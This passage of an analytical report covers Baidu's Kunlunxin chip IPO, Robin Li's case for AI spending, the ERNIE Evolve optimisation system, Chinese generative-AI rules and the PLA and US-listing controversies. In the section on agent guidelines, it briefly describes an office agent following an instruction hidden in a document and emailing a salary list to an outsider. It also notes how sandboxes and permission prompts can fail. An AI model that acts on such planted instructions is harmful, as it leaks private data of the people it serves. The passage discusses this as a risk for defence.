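If Kunlunxin sold a tenth of the company at the target valuation, it would raise $5 billion. Applying the condition to every buyer would then require $15 billion to $35 billion of chip orders. Baidu's entire AI cloud infrastructure revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1.2 billion. Kunlunxin presumably meant the condition for a few large investors, or expected the orders to run over several years.

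Stanciuc (2026), in *Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin is targeting a $50 billion Hong Kong IPO*, observes that the condition blurs the line between shareholder and customer. A buyer might order chips because it likes them, because it wants the shares, or for both reasons. The size of the distortion depends on how much the buyer expects to earn from the shares. If it expects them to rise 20%, its expected gain on a $10 million subscription is $2 million, which would offset overpaying by nearly 7% on $30 million of chips, or by about 3% on $70 million.

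This is a modest incentive for a company that needs chips anyway, and far too little for an investment fund that would have to resell them. The terms therefore suit technology companies. Tencent already buys from Kunlunxin, according to one of Reuters' sources, and ByteDance was considering its chips in June. Even genuine orders from such companies could mislead outsiders, because the shares might have persuaded them to buy early or to choose Kunlunxin over Huawei. Repeat orders from customers who own no shares would be better evidence of demand.

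Coverage of Baidu's results in mid-November 2026 discusses the M100 but mentions no completed listing, so Kunlunxin was probably still waiting.

### Robin Li's changing case for computing power

In November 2023 Li told a forum in Shenzhen that Chinese companies were wasting a great deal of society's resources by building one base model after another. He wanted them to build applications on existing models instead. His advice made some sense because China then had more than 200 large models but few widely used AI products. It also suited Baidu, which had released its chatbot that March and wanted other companies to build on ERNIE.

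Li then firmly supported closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or with its permission. In April 2024 he told Baidu's developer conference that open models, which anyone can download and run, would fall further and further behind.

DeepSeek's open model contradicted that prediction in January 2025 and led investors to ask whether AI companies needed so many chips. Li responded at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 11 February. According to *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* (Lim, 2025), Li accepted that the cost of inference was falling quickly but said "you just cannot stop investing" while the technology was changing so fast. He thought investment had to continue in areas including cloud infrastructure.

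Li argued that a company that stops spending may miss the next advance. That is a reason to keep investing, but not a guide to how much Baidu should invest or whether customers will pay for the result. Hardware also ages quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, Baidu wrote down older assets that no longer met its efficiency requirements, which pushed it to a net loss of 11.2 billion yuan.

Three days after the Dubai talk, Baidu announced that it would make its next generation of ERNIE models open, and it released them on 30 June 2025. Li told investors that DeepSeek had shown how much openness could help a model spread. This reversed his position from the year before. Opening the models also changed what Baidu could charge for, since customers can run them on another company's machines. To win those customers, Baidu has to offer cheaper computing, better service or a stronger closed model.

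By November 2026 Li was making a different case for chips. He said demand for computing had previously come mainly from training, but that training and inference now mattered equally. He expected inference to drive long-term growth in demand for AI chips as companies used more agents. On the investor call a few days later, he added that Baidu's investments in AI cloud infrastructure were paying for themselves sooner. The promotional article on 财新网 reports both remarks but doesn't give the payback period.

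The forecast about inference is reasonable, because an agent may call a model dozens of times for a single task. But Li has a commercial interest in it, since the M100 is close to production and Baidu plans to list its chip company.

Li has not taken back his 2023 criticism of duplicate base models, but Baidu's Ciyuansuo marketplace now earns money from the abundance of models he complained about. He has been much more consistent on spending. He concluded from both the fall in inference costs in 2025 and the growth of inference in 2026 that Baidu should keep building.

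### ERNIE Evolve

If inference is going to use more of Baidu's chips, faster software is worth almost as much as new hardware. Baidu's ERNIE team used an automated research system called ERNIE Evolve to speed up ERNIE 5.5 Flash. Engineers set the goal, marked the code the system could change and used their existing tests to measure success. The system then proposed improvements, rewrote the code, ran experiments and recorded which changes helped.

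In a low-latency test on the P800, the best version generated text about 6.2 times as fast as the baseline and passed all the checks for correct output. In one failed attempt, the system replaced a specialised method of communication between chips with a general-purpose one, and speed fell by 14% in that round because the chips exchanged data less efficiently.

The figures come from Baidu, which does not describe the baseline in detail. A gain this large on unchanged hardware suggests that the original code used the P800 poorly, at least in the test. That is encouraging for Kunlunxin, because its existing chips may be capable of better performance, but engineers starting from well-tuned code should expect a smaller improvement.

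A low-latency test measures how quickly a user gets an answer. A cloud provider's costs depend more on throughput, the total number of tokens a machine produces for all its users. To raise throughput, the provider normally handles many requests together, which makes each user wait a little longer. A change that removes idle time when the machine is serving one person may help little when it is already busy with hundreds. The result therefore does not mean that Baidu can serve its customers with 6.2 times fewer chips, and it is not directly relevant to the computing needed to train ERNIE.

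Even if the full gain carried over to busy machines, it might not reduce Baidu's need for chips for long. The same work would take about 16% as many P800s. But token use in the Chinese MaaS market grew more than fivefold in the last year, and another year like that would use up most of the saving.

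## Chinese AI rules and sales to the state

A Chinese company must get clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before it can offer a chatbot to the public. The same rules can apply to Baidu AI Cloud's customers when they build products on ERNIE, depending mainly on who will use the product.

### The 2023 Interim Measures

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven Chinese central government departments issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

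Providers include anyone who supplies a generative AI service through a programming interface, so Baidu can count as a provider even when people see only another company's app. Providers are responsible for generated content as its producers, so Baidu cannot claim that it merely passed on an illegal answer from ERNIE. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. It must also use training data from lawful sources and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information.

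The content rules are partly political, requiring that generated content uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and not incite subversion or separatism. This affects what Baidu can sell. Newsday reported that ERNIE Bot, Baidu's public chatbot, refuses questions that the government considers politically sensitive.

Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" also need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. The Measures do not define this phrase. A general chatbot with millions of users clearly qualifies, but it is much harder to tell whether a tool that only removes the background from product photographs does.

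"Filing" sounds like sending in a notice, but for a large model it works more like applying for a licence. Guangzhou's municipal guide to AI filings describes the procedure:

1. The company gets a form from the provincial internet office and assesses its own model. Its application includes a security assessment report, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
2. It gives officials two kinds of test account, one with its additional content checks switched on and one without them.
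3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company has to change it or correct the documents and apply again.
4. The CAC carries out its own review and tests, and issues a filing number if the model passes.

The two kinds of account let officials see whether the model itself avoids banned answers or a separate filter catches them. A company that relied entirely on the filter would have a problem if users found a way round it.

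Baidu introduced ERNIE Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the public until that August. It was in the first batch of approved services, along with services from SenseTime and Zhipu AI, according to TechNode (2024). A year later, the authorities had approved more than 180 models, and the services had 564 million registered users in total.

### A bank that builds on ERNIE

If a bank in Guangzhou uses ERNIE through Qianfan to help its employees search internal rules and draft letters, the Interim Measures do not apply, because the bank does not offer the assistant to the public. General laws on data security and personal information still apply, for instance when an employee pastes in a customer's account details.

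The bank then puts the same assistant in its customer app. Han Kun Law Offices (2023), a Chinese law firm, warned that selling AI to a business does not automatically keep it outside the Measures. If the business uses it to serve an open-ended group of people, as in customer service, regulators are likely to treat it as a public service. Calling the release a trial may not prevent this once enough people use it.

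The bank would then also be a provider, although Baidu made the model. It would need user agreements and a way to handle complaints, and it would have to protect what customers type. It would also share responsibility for the assistant's answers, so it would have to consider what the assistant says about politics as well as whether it quotes the right interest rates.

Baidu files the model, and the bank registers its service. Under the Guangzhou guide, registration is for public services that directly call a model already on file and have the "public opinion" character that triggers the filing rules. The bank does not have to submit a security assessment report, but officials review its application before issuing a number. An assistant that can only report balances and explain fees might not need to register, but one that passes any question to ERNIE probably would. A cautious bank would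 ask the provincial office before launch.

Registration does not replace the separate algorithm filing. 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西, three lawyers at Han Kun, explain in a 2026 overview that both the provider of a content-generating service and the company supplying its technology must file if the service could influence public opinion. Baidu and the bank may therefore each have an algorithm to file. This filing requires its own security self-assessment, so the bank may still have to write a report, although by registering it avoids a different one.

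Building on a filed model still saves the bank a good deal of work, because Baidu has already put the model through the regulator's tests. But inspectors can ask a provider to explain its training data, and Baidu knows where that data came from while the bank doesn't, so the bank would be wise to require Baidu's help in the contract. It should also check that the filing covers the version of ERNIE it plans to use.

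The benefit depends on using the model more or less as Baidu supplies it. If a bank instead downloaded an open ERNIE model and retrained it heavily on its own records, that might no longer count as directly calling a filed model. The Guangzhou guide sets no limit on how much a customer can change the model.

These rules favour established model suppliers but give ERNIE little advantage over other approved models. The bank could take the same shorter route with a competitor's filed model, including one it calls through Qianfan.

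### Newer duties

Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content with a visible or audible notice that AI made it, and with hidden data in the file that records the provider's name or code and a content number. If a customer saved a chart made by the bank's assistant and sent it to someone else, the hidden label would help trace it. App stores also have to ask whether an app generates content with AI and check that it has the required labels.

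An amended Cybersecurity Law came into force on 1 January 2026. It affirms state support for AI development and raises fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties (Library of Congress, *China*, 2026). The higher fines matter for ERNIE because the Interim Measures mostly rely on other laws, including this one, for their penalties. Where those laws provide no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

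Rules on ethics reviews followed in March 2026. They require a second review by experts for three kinds of high-risk AI work, including models that can guide public thinking and highly autonomous systems for safety-sensitive settings. ERNIE might fall into the first group, and an agent that controlled traffic signals could fall into the second. Companies can skip the second review if they have already filed the system under the earlier rules and that filing included an ethics review.

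Rules on AI that imitates a human personality took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. They cover services that offer lasting emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Ordinary customer service and office assistants are exempt, so the bank's assistant would normally be exempt too. A companion feature on a smart speaker from Xiaodu, whose head reports to Shen, might be covered. Covered services need a security assessment when they launch, and again if they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

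Agents raise another problem because they can take actions as well as answer questions. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported that the CAC and two economic ministries issued guidelines on them in May 2026. In a translation by the China newsletter Sinocism, the guidelines define agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and carry out actions autonomously. That definition covers Baidu Dazi, the office agent also known as DuMate.

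The CAC's main concerns were leaks of private information, unauthorised actions, and malfunctions, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026). An office agent could cause all three in a single task. For example, an agent asked to summarise a folder might read a salary list, follow an instruction hidden in a document, and email the list to an outsider.

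Developers commonly limit such damage by running an agent in an isolated environment and making it ask permission before important actions. Isolation protects whatever the agent cannot reach, but an agent needs access to real files and accounts to be useful. Permission requests work only if people read them, and an employee who sees fifty a day will probably start approving them automatically. A company considering Baidu Dazi should ask for outside tests of both controls under normal working conditions.

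The guidelines are policy guidance and have less legal force than the Interim Measures. They also promote agents as part of "AI plus", a wider government programme to spread AI through the economy, so some of the officials who supervise Shen's products also want customers to buy more of them.

### Public bodies as customers

As with the bank, the practical question for a government department is whether it is offering the model to the public. A city government is doing so if it puts ERNIE on a website to answer questions about permits, but not if it uses ERNIE to draft internal documents. The Measures' list of exempt users includes companies, research institutes and cultural bodies but not government departments, although the list is open-ended.

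In 2025 the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, issued separate guidelines for using large models in government work, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). Companies that sell models to the state therefore have to meet guidelines written for their government customers as well as the rules for AI providers.

Public bodies also hold information they cannot send to an outside company's servers, so they may need Baidu to install a model on their own machines. Qianfan's token growth is therefore a poor measure of Baidu's sales to the state.

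The Interim Measures encourage the use of "safe and reliable" chips, software and computing power. This wording suits Baidu, which can offer Kunlunxin chips, particularly if a public buyer takes it to mean Chinese technology. Huawei can also offer Chinese chips.

### The military research report

In January 2024 the South China Morning Post linked ERNIE to the Information Engineering University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Its article *China’s military lab AI connects to commercial large language models* described a paper by Sun Yifeng and colleagues at the university. According to the newspaper, their military AI system turned sensor data and frontline reports into text or images, passed them to commercial models and then wrote its own follow-up prompts.

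One experiment simulated the US military action in Libya in 2011. The military system supplied information about both sides' weapons and positions, and after several exchanges the models predicted the next American move, according to the newspaper. Newsday instead reported that the researchers had asked ERNIE Bot for Libyan plans to respond to a US attack. In another experiment, the team gave Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, a military map to analyze.

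The newspaper first described a "physical link" between ERNIE and the PLA unit. It later changed this to say that the laboratory had tested its system on Baidu's model, a much weaker claim. By then the report had alarmed investors. Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell about 11.5% on 15 January, the first trading day after publication, cutting the company's value by HK$36 billion.

The same day, Baidu's *Response to Media Reports* (2024), which Robin Li signed for the board, denied that the company had worked with the paper's authors or their institutions or provided them with a tailored service. It said they had used functions available to anyone. Baidu had earlier told the newspaper that it knew nothing about the project.

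This statement denies a partnership but leaves open whether the researchers used ERNIE. They could have done so without a partnership, because ERNIE Bot had been open to the public for months. According to Baidu, the paper also mentioned OpenAI's GPT models, which few people would take as evidence that OpenAI was working with the Chinese military.

Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* goes further, calling the paper vague and badly written and arguing that it contains no military AI and no experiment on ERNIE or Spark. Baidu's statement is only partly consistent with this, because the company accepted that the authors had written prompts and received answers from language models. On either account, the paper is poor evidence that Baidu helped the army.

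Baidu would find it harder to give a similar assurance about its newer open models, which the army could run on a private network. The company could truthfully deny a partnership without knowing whether the army was using ERNIE.

In the 2024 statement, Baidu also promised to run its AI business in line with applicable law and "best corporate practices". This commits Baidu to obeying the rules but is not a safety plan. The Interim Measures mainly cover content, data and users' rights, and set no specific test for whether a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. A Baidu customer worried about such risks would need a more detailed commitment.

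### The US list of Chinese military companies

On 8 June 2026 the US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, put Baidu on its list of Chinese military companies. The update added 65 entities, including Alibaba, and removed ten, according to Slaughter and Smith (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the department had posted a version naming Baidu in February but withdrew it within minutes without explanation.

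Baidu (2026) rejected the decision the next day, saying it was neither a Chinese military company nor a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. Under US law, the second category can include companies with research partnerships with China's industry ministry, so a company may qualify without supplying the army. Baidu could therefore still qualify even if everyone accepted its denial of ties to one military university.

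Baidu also said that the list was not a sanctions list and did not restrict trading in its shares, and that limits on US government purchasing would not affect its business. The listing should make little difference to a Chinese bank or city government. But Slaughter and Smith warn that dealing with listed companies creates risks for US government contractors and their suppliers. A foreign car maker that also sells to the US military might avoid Baidu AI Cloud for its Chinese operations, even if the law allowed it to use the service.

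Investors reacted much less strongly than they had to the 2024 newspaper report. Baidu's US-traded shares were down 2.1% on the afternoon of the announcement. Investors already knew about the February version, and Tencent had been on the list since 2025. Baidu still appears to be on it.
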